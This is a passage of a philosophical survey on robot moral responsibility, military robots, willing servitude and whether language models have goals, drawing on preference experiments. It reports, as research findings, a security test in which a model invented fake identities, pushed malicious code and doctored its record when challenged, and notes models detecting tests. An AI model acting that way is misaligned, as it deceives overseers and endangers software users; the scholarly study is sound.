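In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, Coeckelbergh (2009) thinks that Floridi and Sanders set the threshold for moral agency too low. He also objects that they assume, like the philosophers they criticise, that we can find out what is really going on inside a system. We can't do this even with other people. Judges in a murder trial, for example, cannot inspect the defendant's mind at the moment of the crime, so they have to reconstruct what happened, imagine what he was thinking, and go by how he appears.

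Coeckelbergh would treat robots the same way. If a military robot appears to be conscious, rational and free, we should ascribe "virtual" moral responsibility to it, whatever it is like inside. In 2009 he thought no robot appeared this way, and until one did, we should blame robots' users and designers. Virtual responsibility would justify only virtual punishment, in which the robot merely has to appear to suffer. This could satisfy people's desire for revenge without hurting anyone, but Coeckelbergh is unenthusiastic and suspects it would make society less humane.

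Coeckelbergh's comparison with trials supports his view less than he thinks. Judges use appearances as evidence of what the defendant intended, and if new evidence shows that they were fooled, we say that they convicted an innocent man. Coeckelbergh grants that some reconstructions of a crime are better than others, but it is hard to see what would make them better if there were no fact for them to get right. Semler points out that we can rely on how other people behave because we already know that humans are conscious, whereas we have no such knowledge about robots.

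Designers also decide how a robot appears. An arms manufacturer could give an aircraft a remorseful voice and so, on Coeckelbergh's view, give it virtual responsibility for the bombing. The manufacturer would then have an obvious interest in making its products seem guilty.

### Whether these views change the subject

One might object that these writers have only redefined "moral agent" rather than discovered a new kind. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, holds that accountability is central to the meaning of "moral agency" and that only conscious beings can sensibly be held accountable, because it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can experience such things as pride and shame. Brey (2014) suggests calling artifacts with moral implications "moral factors" instead of moral agents. Misselhorn accepts that some artificial systems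 are moral agents in a basic sense, but not that they are full ethical agents.

The four main replies differ. Floridi and Sanders admit that they are extending the class of moral agents, and accept this because it lets them discuss the good and evil that software does without settling whether it has a mind. Coeckelbergh says he leaves the definition of moral agency unchanged and widens only the range of "others" with whom we have social relations. Gogoshin denies that ordinary praise and blame depend on the demanding sense of "responsible". Cogley thinks it doesn't matter whether machine guilt is really guilt, as long as it serves the same function.

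Using a word in a new way is harmless if nobody draws the old conclusions from it, but people may draw them when a robot is called "accountable". Suppose a robot aircraft kills prisoners, the enemy asks who will answer for the deaths, and the army replies that the aircraft is accountable. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, the reply means only that the aircraft was the source of the evil, which the enemy already knew, though it sounds like an answer to their question.

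Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, describe a similar danger in government offices, where responsibility can dissipate because officials work with AI systems of disputed moral status. They call such arrangements "ethics sinks". They think people create these sinks through the way they design the systems and the offices, and can avoid them by keeping clear lines of human accountability. An army could do this by naming an officer to answer for each robot, though this would raise the same doubt about fairness as the "blank check".

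### Full moral agents who are unlike us

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, imagines a robot that lacks consciousness but meets the full standard for moral agency, acting from moral reasons and not just in line with them. Semler argues that when a moral decision has to be made, we may still prefer one to the other between this robot and an equally competent human, because the robot, unlike the human, would have no moral status of its own and no felt emotions.

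In the thesis that develops this argument, Semler compares a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic has to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because she needs to get home to a sick cat. It doesn't much matter whether the mechanic is a human or a robot, as long as it takes her request seriously. The commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on an operation that may kill her. Here Semler prefers a human, because soldiers need to feel that they and their commander are in it together, and because a commander who decides wrongly should feel terrible about it. Semler would also keep robots off juries, partly because jurors should be people who could find themselves in the defendant's position. A robot doctor might be fine for a single screening but less suitable for years of treatment.

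Semler says that, because of the difference in moral status, a robot of this kind could wrong us but we could not wrong it, so we should punish it in whatever way gets the best results. This could include punishing it in advance or for something it did not do. Semler can therefore accept that mistakenly punishing the innocent aircraft in Sparrow's example does not wrong it, and still hold that the aircraft that dropped the bomb is guilty.

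This is consistent but uncomfortable. If the guilty aircraft deserves blame, the innocent one doesn't, and treating them alike seems unfair. Semler could answer that blaming the innocent one is a mistake but not an injustice, since nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it. That answer assumes that only conscious beings have moral status, which Semler doesn't defend and some philosophers reject. Someone who thinks that a robot's plan to build a telescope gives it interests of its own will think that the army has wronged the innocent aircraft and owes it an apology.

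The table shows how each view would treat a robot that bombed the prisoners on purpose, assuming that it feels nothing.

| View | Can we blame it? | Can we punish it? | Can we wrong it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cogley | Yes, within the domain it understands | Only in the sense of punishment* | No |
| Gogoshin | It can be responsible, but blaming it may be pointless | We can correct it, but retribution has no place | Not just because it is responsible |
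| Hellström | People will, more as its autonomous power grows | Perhaps, if it learns from blame | Left open |
| Floridi and Sanders | It is accountable and evil, but not responsible | Not as a responsible offender | We can act on it for good or evil |
| Coeckelbergh | Virtually, if it appears to be a moral agent | Virtually, if it appears to suffer | Left open |
| Semler | Yes, if it has the four capacities, though it cannot feel guilt | Yes, in whatever way works best | No |

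## The view that a robot able to bear guilt may not be made a soldier

Armies want robot weapons partly so that fewer of their own soldiers die. When the enemy shoots down a robot aircraft, the army loses expensive equipment but no pilot. Sparrow thinks that a robot capable of guilt would not have this advantage, because "our machines would have become our soldiers." On his view, nobody could really punish a robot unless its suffering mattered as a human's does, and then its death would matter as much too.

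This view creates a paradox for anyone who hopes to close the responsibility gap by building robots that can answer for their own crimes. A robot that could be guilty of killing prisoners could not also be one that an army can sacrifice without moral loss.

Despite the paradox, sending such a robot to war might sometimes be justified, as most people think sending humans is. In *Can machines be people?*, Sparrow says that commanders would have to take as much care to preserve these robots' lives as they do with human fighters. He accepts that robots might choose targets more reliably than humans in air combat, where a decision may take a fraction of a second and depend only on electronic sensors. An army might therefore have a good reason to send a robot as the best pilot available, even if its death would be as bad as anyone else's.

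The paradox also depends on the robot mattering as much as a human. If it had only about as much moral standing as a dog, it would be better to send it across a minefield than a human, though the army should still regret losing it. Sparrow can show that sending the robot gains nothing only if the robot is a person.

### When a machine would matter as much as a human

Sparrow decides this with the Turing Triage Test. A hospital's AI passes if choosing between saving it and saving a patient is as hard as choosing between two patients. A similar choice could arise in battle if a rescue helicopter had room for a wounded soldier or a damaged robot, but not both.

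The doctor must do more than hesitate. Sparrow says that a moral dilemma must leave someone genuinely torn, and that it must at least be conceivable that the choice will haunt them. The response must also be reasonable. A deranged doctor who let a patient die to save a laptop would not show that the laptop was a person, just as people who saw canals on Mars through weak telescopes did not show that Mars had canals. Sparrow therefore treats the test as a thought experiment. It is meant to show that people who call a machine a person commit themselves to the view that it could sometimes be reasonable to let a human die to save it.

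In *The Turing Triage Test*, Sparrow illustrates his doubts with the example of a machine that looks like a filing cabinet covered in lights. An engineer tells the staff which pattern of lights means that it is in pain, and they try to prevent it. Then she returns and says that she was reading the wrong manual, and that a different pattern means pain. Sparrow thinks that after this, nobody can be sure that the new manual is right or that the machine feels anything. We have no such doubt about other people in general. When someone burns a hand, we see that they are in pain without having to infer it.

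Sparrow says that machines cannot pass without expressive bodies and faces, but he thinks that even an android that looked exactly like a human would fail once people learned what it was. They could always wonder whether its designers had made it grimace without making it feel. He leaves open whether an artificial being with an organic body could pass.

This doubt is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the machine feels nothing. A doctor who thought there was a fair chance that the AI was a person might well be torn, and might later be haunted by the thought of having killed one. Sparrow replies to the charge of prejudice against machines that his claim is about whether concepts such as grief and remorse could sensibly apply to a machine at all, not about how people happen to react. But he does not settle whether there could be machines with moral standing that humans were unable to recognise.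 If there could, an army might send persons to their deaths while believing it was saving lives.

### Zárdai's dilemma

Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, goes further than Sparrow and argues that nobody should build robots that can be guilty and send them to fight. The argument is a dilemma about any robot that would decide for itself whether to kill:

1. If the robot lacks capacities very similar to a human's, it cannot make moral judgments as humans do, and nobody can properly hold it responsible or punish it. It should not be making decisions to kill.
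2. If the robot has those capacities, it could be responsible. But it would then be cruel to create it solely to send it to war.
3. Either way, nobody should build such a robot for war.

The capacities that Zárdai has in mind include:

- having values and being able to reflect on them;
- making plans, ranking its goals and revising them;
- feeling things, being vulnerable, and knowing that it has something to lose if it is injured or destroyed;
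- feeling empathy and taking other people's needs into account;
- recognising facts as moral reasons, as when a sister's illness is a reason to visit her;
- noticing when someone is coercing it or when it may lack important information;
- understanding praise and blame, and being able to praise and blame others.

Zárdai thought in 2023 that no existing machine had these abilities, but saw no obstacle in principle to building one that did.

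The list includes feeling, and Zárdai's working assumption, which the paper does not try to prove, is that a robot with the other capacities would be conscious. Zárdai supports this by pointing out that several of the capacities draw on experience. For instance, we use our own feelings when we share someone's grief, and we can reflect on those feelings when deciding what to do.

Zárdai illustrates this with an American patrol in Afghanistan that expected an ambush. A family sent a child out to tend the animals and see where the soldiers were. The soldiers could have treated her as a combatant, because she was gathering information that endangered them, but they did not shoot. Zárdai considers whether an absolute ban on killing children or some form of compassion explains this, and finds compassion more likely because the rules of war contain no such ban.

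The soldiers may have spared the child for another reason, such as judging that they could avoid the ambush by dispersing and so didn't need to kill her. Even if compassion stopped them, it doesn't follow that only compassion could have. Semler would say that a robot could feel nothing for the child and still recognise her life as a strong reason not to shoot.

### How strong the two halves are

The first half of the dilemma rests on the idea that whoever decides to kill must be capable of moral responsibility. Sparrow mentions a related argument based on the work of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even enemies trying to kill each other must acknowledge each other as persons. If Nagel is right, a robot cannot treat its enemies properly until it is a person too. Simpson and Müller would reject the first half, because they think that if using robots makes civilians safer, an army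 may use them even if the robots are not responsible for anything.

Zárdai allows an exception for simple weapons whose operators completely understand how the weapons choose targets and when they fire, so that the operators can answer for what the weapons do. The exception would not cover a robot that reasoned as widely as a human but in an alien way. Zárdai thinks arming such a robot would be very dangerous, because people would not understand its goals.

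It is less clear that a responsible robot must be so much like a human. Zárdai says that it needn't have had a human birth or childhood, but that its reasoning must work as ours does. Yet if a robot understood why killing prisoners was wrong and could refrain for that reason, it's hard to see why reasoning differently from us would excuse it for killing them. Such a robot might be responsible for its acts but lack the feelings that would make sending it to war cruel, in which case neither half of the dilemma would apply.

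The second half is strongest if the robot can suffer. Zárdai argues that it would then be wrong to ignore its pain and fear and send it into danger. It would also have a "barren one-dimensional life", with none of the other purposes that human soldiers have, such as supporting a family or starting a business after leaving the army. Zárdai compares making such robots to creating slaves.

Zárdai adds that such robots might not be good soldiers, because they could be bored, frightened, corrupt or tempted to revolt, and their performance would stay within the human range. The claim about performance is doubtful. A person with unusually fast reflexes is no less human, and a robot could reason about morality as humans do while aiming much faster. But the chance of revolt is a real problem for an army that wanted robots in order to avoid the troubles of human soldiers.

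### Robots that feel no pain

One way to escape the paradox is to build robots that can be guilty but cannot suffer. Cogley thinks robots with machine guilt would be like this, so an army could hold them responsible and also send them to war in place of humans. Engineers could keep them free of pain by leaving out anything like the mechanisms that let animals feel pain from extreme temperatures, harmful pressure and dangerous chemicals.

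This may work for a robot that only flies aircraft and identifies targets, but it is less convincing for a human-level robot. People born unable to feel physical pain can still be frightened, lonely or bereaved, so leaving out a robot's pain sensors would not show that it lacked such feelings. Cogley recognises a duty to find out whether robots have the capacities that would make it possible to wrong them, rather than assume they don't.

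If engineers did manage to remove all of the robot's feelings, whether this solved the problem would depend on whether Semler or Véliz is right. If Semler is right, the robot could still be guilty, and since nobody could wrong it, the paradox would disappear. If Véliz is right, removing its feelings would also remove its ability to act for moral reasons, and the army would again have a weapon that cannot be held responsible for what it does.

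If the robot that wants to build a telescope would be harmed by losing that project, even though it felt nothing, then removing its capacity for pain would not make its death harmless. Cogley avoids this problem by limiting the robots' aims as well as their pain, but a human-level robot could presumably form new aims.

### Robots that want to serve

Another proposal is to build robots that can suffer but enjoy their work. Petersen's first defence of robot servitude (2007) went against a consensus in the literature and Petersen's own expectations. In a fuller defence, *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which can make almost any kind of person, from flesh or metal, at the press of a button.

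Petersen first imagines a button that makes an ordinary human baby. It is hard to say why pressing it would be worse than using fertility treatment. Pressing a button that makes a robot with interests much like ours seems no worse, since what a person is made of should not matter. It also doesn't seem wrong to make someone who especially enjoys mathematics or loves helping others, since people could be born that way. The last button makes a robot whose great pleasure is doing laundry. Petersen can find no good reason to forbid pressing it if the other buttons are permissible.

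One objection is that the laundry robot would have no real freedom. Petersen answers that humans also start with desires they did not choose, such as hunger, and that the robot could reflect on its wish to do laundry and perhaps reason itself out of it. If it did, forcing it to continue would be wrong. Until then, people would be using it for their purposes while it pursued its own, which Petersen thinks Kant's ethics allows. Whether a designed goal can be the robot's own is a separate dispute.

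A different objection is that the laundry robot's life would be poor compared with a sculptor's. But making a sculptor instead would have created a different robot, not given the laundry robot a better life. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem, because it is hard to say whom an act wrongs if the supposed victim would never have existed without it. Petersen allows that making the sculptor might be better overall, but thinks the possibility of a better life does not make it wrong to create a worthwhile one.

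This is a serious defence of robot launderers, but Petersen does not extend it to soldiers. Petersen thinks it would be wrong to design a person who strongly desires to kill or craves tasks dangerous to them. Designing a robot to long for combat would be wrong on both grounds. Petersen also admits to a lingering feeling that something is wrong even with the cases the argument covers.

An army might try to satisfy Petersen by building a robot that loves protecting civilians and kills only reluctantly. Such a robot would still be eager to do something dangerous to itself. Petersen suggests that engineers could make robots for which tasks dangerous to humans would be safe. The robot's mind might stay on a computer far from the fighting and control the aircraft by radio, so that losing the aircraft would not kill anyone on the army's side. But a human drone pilot can already do that, and Sparrow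 points out that people want autonomous weapons partly because enemies can attack the communications link. If the robot's mind has to be in the aircraft to avoid relying on that link, the robot can die when the aircraft is destroyed.

### Wronging a robot by how one makes it

Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, finds Petersen's claim that nobody is harmed quite convincing, but still thinks building willing servants may be immoral. Chomanski objects that their makers show the vice of manipulativeness. This objection avoids the nonidentity problem, because people can act from a bad attitude without leaving anyone worse off. Chomanski also reports Schwitzgebel and Garza's objection that extremely servile robots would lack self-respect. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants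 would violate their autonomy.

Chomanski compares two ways a professor might get a student to become his intellectual heir. In the first, the student has just arrived at university with no idea what career she wants. The professor gradually instils a love of philosophy in her and then gives her misleading career advice. In the second, the student already has values of her own, and the professor slips a mind-control pill into her water. Both acts are wrong, but the pill is worse because it overrides a mind that had already developed independently of him. Chomanski argues that programming a new robot is more like the first case, since there is no existing mind to override.

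The same comparison applies if an army tries to remove the wrong by removing the robot's outside goals. If a robot already wants to build a telescope, erasing that wish when it joins the army would be like giving it the pill, because the army would be destroying something the robot cared about in order to avoid an inconvenience. If the army builds a robot that never has such wishes, it takes nothing from anyone, and any wrong lies in making someone with so little to live for, or in the attitude of its makers.

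Chomanski concludes that the law should generally permit people to build willing servants, except perhaps extremely servile ones. But Chomanski assumes that the robots serve acceptable needs in acceptable ways, so the argument doesn't support building persons to fight an unjust war. Zárdai disputes whether even a just war would meet that condition.

### Volunteers, conscripts and refusal

Human soldiers also risk death for other people's purposes, but Zárdai argues that their case is different because they had lives before they joined the army and most do not spend the rest of their lives in it. Zárdai sets aside robots that would lead full lives with a period of military service.

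Suppose a civilian robot enlists because the wages will pay for its telescope. It understands the danger, could have taken another job, and may leave after three years. The objection to creating someone solely for war would not apply to this robot. If it is permissible to send a human volunteer to war on the same terms, it's hard to see why it would be wrong to send the robot. Sparrow's point would still hold, since the robot's death would be as great a loss as the human's, but the army would not have wronged the robot by letting it enlist.

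Conscripts are a harder comparison for Zárdai because, like robots, they do not choose to serve. But their governments did not create them for war. A government might pay people to have more children because it expects to need soldiers in twenty years. Many people would find this distasteful, but the children could still have good lives. It would be much worse to raise them in barracks and never let them leave. This suggests that the main wrong is giving someone no life apart from war, rather than creating them with war in mind.

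Wanting to build a telescope would not by itself excuse a robot from service, just as a conscript usually cannot avoid service by saying that he has a novel to finish. The robot has a better argument for refusing if it never agreed to fight and owes the country nothing. Defenders of conscription often say that citizens should help defend a state that protects them, but a robot that the army built, owns and may scrap has received no such protection. If it had a citizen's rights, it might also have a citizen's duties.

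The robot's outside goals would still matter, because they are part of what it would lose by dying. They could also make it want to leave, and even on Petersen's permissive view, the army would then have to let it go.

An army might prefer a robot that cares only about its mission and so never wants to refuse an order. But such a robot would spare surrendering soldiers only when this helped the mission. To spare them for their own sake, a robot must care about something that can conflict with its orders. It could then refuse to bomb them, and might also decide that the war was unjust and refuse to fight at all.

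## Whether a human-level robot would have goals of its own

Sparrow's argument from goals to punishment starts with a guess that a robot with human-level intellect would "presumably" have goals and desires beyond its military role. This combines three claims: that the robot has goals at all, that some of them go beyond the job people built it for, and that they are its own in the sense that responsibility requires. A homing missile arguably has a goal, since it keeps correcting its course towards a tank, but it has no goal beyond its job. A robot that is saving up for a telescope does have one, but if an engineer had put that wish there as a joke, one might doubt that it was really the robot's own.

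A human-level robot that could carry out orders would at least have goals in the sense that a missile does. If the enemy blocked one road, the robot would look for another. It is less obvious that it would want anything beyond carrying out its orders.

### Intelligence and private projects

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at finding the means to an end, and this skill does not determine an agent's final goals. For example, a brilliant system could have calculating more digits of pi as its only final goal.

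If Bostrom is right, a human-level robot could know everything about telescopes and not want one, because it only wanted its missions to succeed. Private projects would then not follow from intellect. But Bostrom's claim is only about which combinations of intellect and goals are possible. Which goals a robot is likely to have depends on how people make it. An army that managed to program a single goal would get a very different robot from an army that trained one on a vast amount of human writing. So Sparrow could still be right about the robots that people actually build, but not because of their intellect alone.

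Even a robot with one final goal would form other goals as means to it, which philosophers call instrumental goals. A robot whose goal is to hold a hill has reason to seek fuel and avoid being destroyed, because otherwise it can't hold the hill. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) gives an example from a security test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported. While pursuing the goal it had been given, the model invented several fake identities and tried to get the maintainer of some software to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

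The fact that nobody programmed those steps doesn't make them the model's own goals. The fake identities were presumably useful to the model only for its task, just as money is useful to a robot that wants it only for better sensors. People sometimes come to love a means for its own sake, as a miser loves money, and a robot might too. Whether it did would depend on the particular robot, and we couldn't infer it from the robot's intelligence.

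### Consistent preferences

Since nobody has built a human-level robot, the nearest evidence comes from language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented pairs in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much the model wavers about it. They looked for the numbers that best fitted the model's choices under this rule:

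P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. For example, if the averages of two outcomes are 1 apart and their variances add to 1, the model should choose the one with the higher average about 84% of the time. If the rule also predicts choices the researchers did not use to fit it, the model has something like a single ranking of all the outcomes.

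The rule worked better for larger models, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a bicycle and a bicycle to a parrot. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

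These preferences included some that no developer is likely to have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences would reverse, and found that larger models ranked big reversals lower than smaller models did.

This is some evidence that models have preferences beyond being useful to the user. But the models' answers had no consequences in these tests, and something can rank options consistently without wanting any of them, as a price list does.

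Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for the outcomes they ranked highly. Their seven models also had consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if an entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a particular nationality. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome the sponsor would pay for.

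Entries written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Entries written after an instruction to try hard beat the others 76.8% of the time, so the models had not already been doing their best.

One explanation is that the models did not believe in the sponsor. But they wrote worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, with those entries winning 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated consequence. So the models did not ignore consequences altogether, though training against helping with harm might explain this result. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes do not reveal the kind of desires that motivate animals.

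That seems right about the preferences they tested. If a woman said she longed for a telescope but never worked harder for one than for a pencil, we would doubt her. This is a problem for Sparrow's premise, because losing something is a penalty only for someone who wants it. But Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and other experiments have found closer links between models' stated preferences and their behaviour. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue, 2025) found that the two reliably correlated in a virtual environment, though more strongly in some models than in others.

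### What models choose to do

Preferences about which work to do may be better evidence of goals than preferences about distant lives. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same job, one twice as long as the other. Models chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. The difference was larger in more capable models.

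In another experiment, Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, then made up questions that called for similar writing. When models chose which of two questions to answer, nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to all nine types of question that people had asked on the website Quora. Given a choice between its favourite and least favourite types, a typical model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time.

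The researchers also gave the models free time. When the models could only write, they wrote similar essays. Another AI model classed 336 of the 400 essays as "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. When the models could also search the web and run programs, their choices varied. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

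Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not deliberately train some of these preferences. Customers want AI to do their tedious work, so a company has no reason to teach its models to avoid it. There is also no obvious reason for a model to dislike real estate tasks, which ranked at or near the bottom of the models' preferences among industries. The researchers conclude that AIs seem to have private preferences, much as individual people do.

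The experiments don't fully support this. Human writing is full of complaints about boring work, and a model that learned from it could have picked up the dislike without anyone intending that. Wang and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the models from before developers trained them to be assistants. The leisure result may also be weak evidence of goals. The models favoured questions whose answers resembled what they would have written anyway, which might show only a tendency to produce familiar text. GPT 5.4 read about astronomy when someone gave it free time, but it didn't save money or neglect its work to do so, as a person with a real passion might.

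Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs similar tests in case its models have interests that matter morally. According to *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), its welfare assessments cover which tasks a model prefers and when it ends a conversation. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which models chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted their choices. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than any other model tested, and was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that let it explore on its own.

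Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, so a preference for helpful, harmless tasks is weak evidence of goals beyond the assigned role. The preference for exploring may be better evidence. But Wang and colleagues point out that Anthropic's tests covered only five features of tasks, so they could hardly have detected a specific goal such as building a telescope.

Claude Sonnet 5 made choices that conflict more openly with its role. Anthropic reports that it was more willing than earlier models to trade helpfulness for changes aimed at its own welfare. It was also the first model to criticise the rule about hard constraints in its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. However, Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Discussing a newer model in *Claude Opus 5*,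 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that these assessments depend on answers to test questions, and that the newer model seems to be better at giving the right answers.

### Preferences that belong to a role

Another explanation for all these results is that the preferences belong to a character the model is playing. Developers train models to write what a helpful assistant would say, but a model can also play a pirate or a villain. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) examines how two models internally represent what each character prefers.

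They had the models choose between tasks and found a pattern of internal activity that predicted which tasks they favoured. To test whether this pattern affected the choice, they altered it in one of the models, Gemma-3-27B. By strengthening the pattern for one task and weakening it for the other, they could make the chance that the model chose a given task as low as about 1% or as high as about 99%, so the pattern helps cause the choice.

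When Gemma played its usual assistant character, the pattern ranked harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the ranking reversed when Gilg and colleagues told it to play an evil character. They found no clear evidence that the model has preferences that stay the same whichever character it plays, as an actor's own wishes do from role to role.

The preferences may still be real. If a robot played the same character all its life, planned for the future as that character and gave things up for its sake, it would be odd to say that the robot itself wanted nothing. But it matters how easily the character can change. Adding "you adore cheese" to the instructions was enough to make the models favour tasks about cheese. If an officer could replace the robot's wish for a telescope with a single sentence, taking the telescope away would hardly be a serious penalty. The larger models that Mazeika and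 colleagues tested did rank changes to their own preferences low, but this doesn't show that they could resist such changes.

### Whether these are goals at all

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current AI only appears to have goals, because it is designed only to optimise outcomes that people specified in advance. They think it lacks even the basic agency of a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

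The contrast is weaker than they suggest. A bacterium did not choose survival as its goal and can't decide to want something else, and nobody seems to have specified the preferences that Wang and colleagues found. A better reason to treat the bacterium differently is that its goal concerns its own existence. Fourie describes enactivist philosophers, who think that an agent's standards of success must come from what it needs to keep existing. On this view, an aircraft that had to find its own fuel and repair itself might come closer to being an agent than one with a ground crew. But this view doesn't help much with the telescope, since nobody needs a telescope to stay alive, and many human goals are also unnecessary for survival.

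Formosa and colleagues make a stronger argument about autonomy. They think an autonomous agent's values must be authentic, which rules out values that come from manipulation or oppression. The agent must also be able to examine and change its values, and it needs a reasonable range of worthwhile options. They borrow an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. A robot that could choose its targets but never refuse to fight would be in a somewhat similar position.

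Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems that they can't critically revise. Sonnet 5's criticism of its constitution may be a small sign of that ability, though criticising a rule is not the same as changing one's values. The comparison also helps Sparrow's argument, since people raised under oppression still have goals that others can frustrate. If the comparison holds, AI systems have goals but lack ownership of them. Formosa and colleagues do not rule out that a future system could be a limited moral agent, even without consciousness, if it could weigh ethical principles in a wide range of new situations.

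Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a different case against current language models:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose acts express its commitments.
2. To have commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. Having this kind of agency is what it means to have free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
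4. Language models do not have such thoughts and cannot regard their acts as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

A thermometer illustrates what Keshet means by thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet thinks the same is true of a language model's words. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and usually picks one partly at random. If an aircraft's program gave "fire" a probability of 70% and "hold" 30%, and a random draw came up "fire", nobody would call the draw a decision.

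Keshet is right about the draw, but a defender of machine choice would say the decision lies in the process that made "fire" the likelier word. Keshet replies that this process is only statistical and does not evaluate reasons. It is hard to be sure of this from a description of how models produce words because, as List would point out, a description of a pilot's neurons firing would leave out the pilot's reasons too. Gilg and colleagues found that at least one model represents how favourable its options are, and that this affects what it chooses. This is a kind of evaluation, though it falls well short of a commitment.

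Keshet's best evidence is that a model may produce an argument that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Someone committed to keeping promises would see a problem. Libert and colleagues found that rewording had large effects, which suggests a similar lack of commitment. But future systems might be more consistent. Keshet's argument also covers only systems that learn by predicting the next word and produce their output by sampling, and a human-level robot might work differently.

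If a human-level robot did have goals of its own, Keshet would still require its thoughts to mean something to it, and would not accept the right behaviour as proof that they did. Keshet takes no position on what makes a thought meaningful to the thinker, so the argument gives no clear way to tell whether a robot met this requirement.

### Ann and Beth

Suppose engineers solved all these problems and built a robot that has feelings and lasting goals beyond its military role, understands moral reasons, and can reflect on its values and endorse the ones it thinks best. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even this robot may not be responsible for what it does, because of how it acquired these capacities and values.

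They rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but years of careful thought have convinced her that many other things matter more. Their dean fails to persuade Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. He then has brainwashers give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth knows nothing about this. Afterwards she loves working all day, and fully approves of her life when she reflects on it.

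Ann and Beth are now psychologically alike in every relevant way, yet Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, we can't tell whether someone is autonomous from their present state of mind alone, because autonomy also depends on their history. This would be a problem for anyone who thinks the right mental capacities are enough for responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is more like Beth, because other people gave it its character.

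Chomanski pointed out that a new robot, unlike Beth, has no existing mind to override. But Mele considers a similar case, in which a devil creates an agent with certain values that it cannot shed. The devil overrides nothing, but Mele still thinks these values are not authentically the agent's, because the agent cannot shed them and did not arrange this for itself. By contrast, a smoker who paid a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes could not shed the disgust, but it would still be hers because she had arranged it.

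Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that a robot's most basic values fail this test. They accept that robots can learn and surprise their designers, but they think a robot would not act or even learn unless it started with a goal. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this goal is set by a reward function that scores the system's results. The designers choose the function and the robot can't discard it, so Hakli and Mäkelä think it undermines the robot's responsibility for the actions it leads to.

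Hakli and Mäkelä are tentative in this paper, but in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) they argue outright that robots cannot be autonomous in the way that responsibility requires, because they are products of engineering. They add that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot share responsibility as a member of a team with humans either. On their view, a pilot could not share the blame for a massacre with the aircraft that helped carry it out.

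### Whether upbringing is any different

One objection is that people don't choose their genes or their parents either. Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may fully determine a person's character, but say that what matters is the kind of cause. Beth's case suggests that the difference may be whether the cause bypasses the person's judgement. The dean first tried to persuade her, which would have left her free to disagree, and then resorted to a method that did not.

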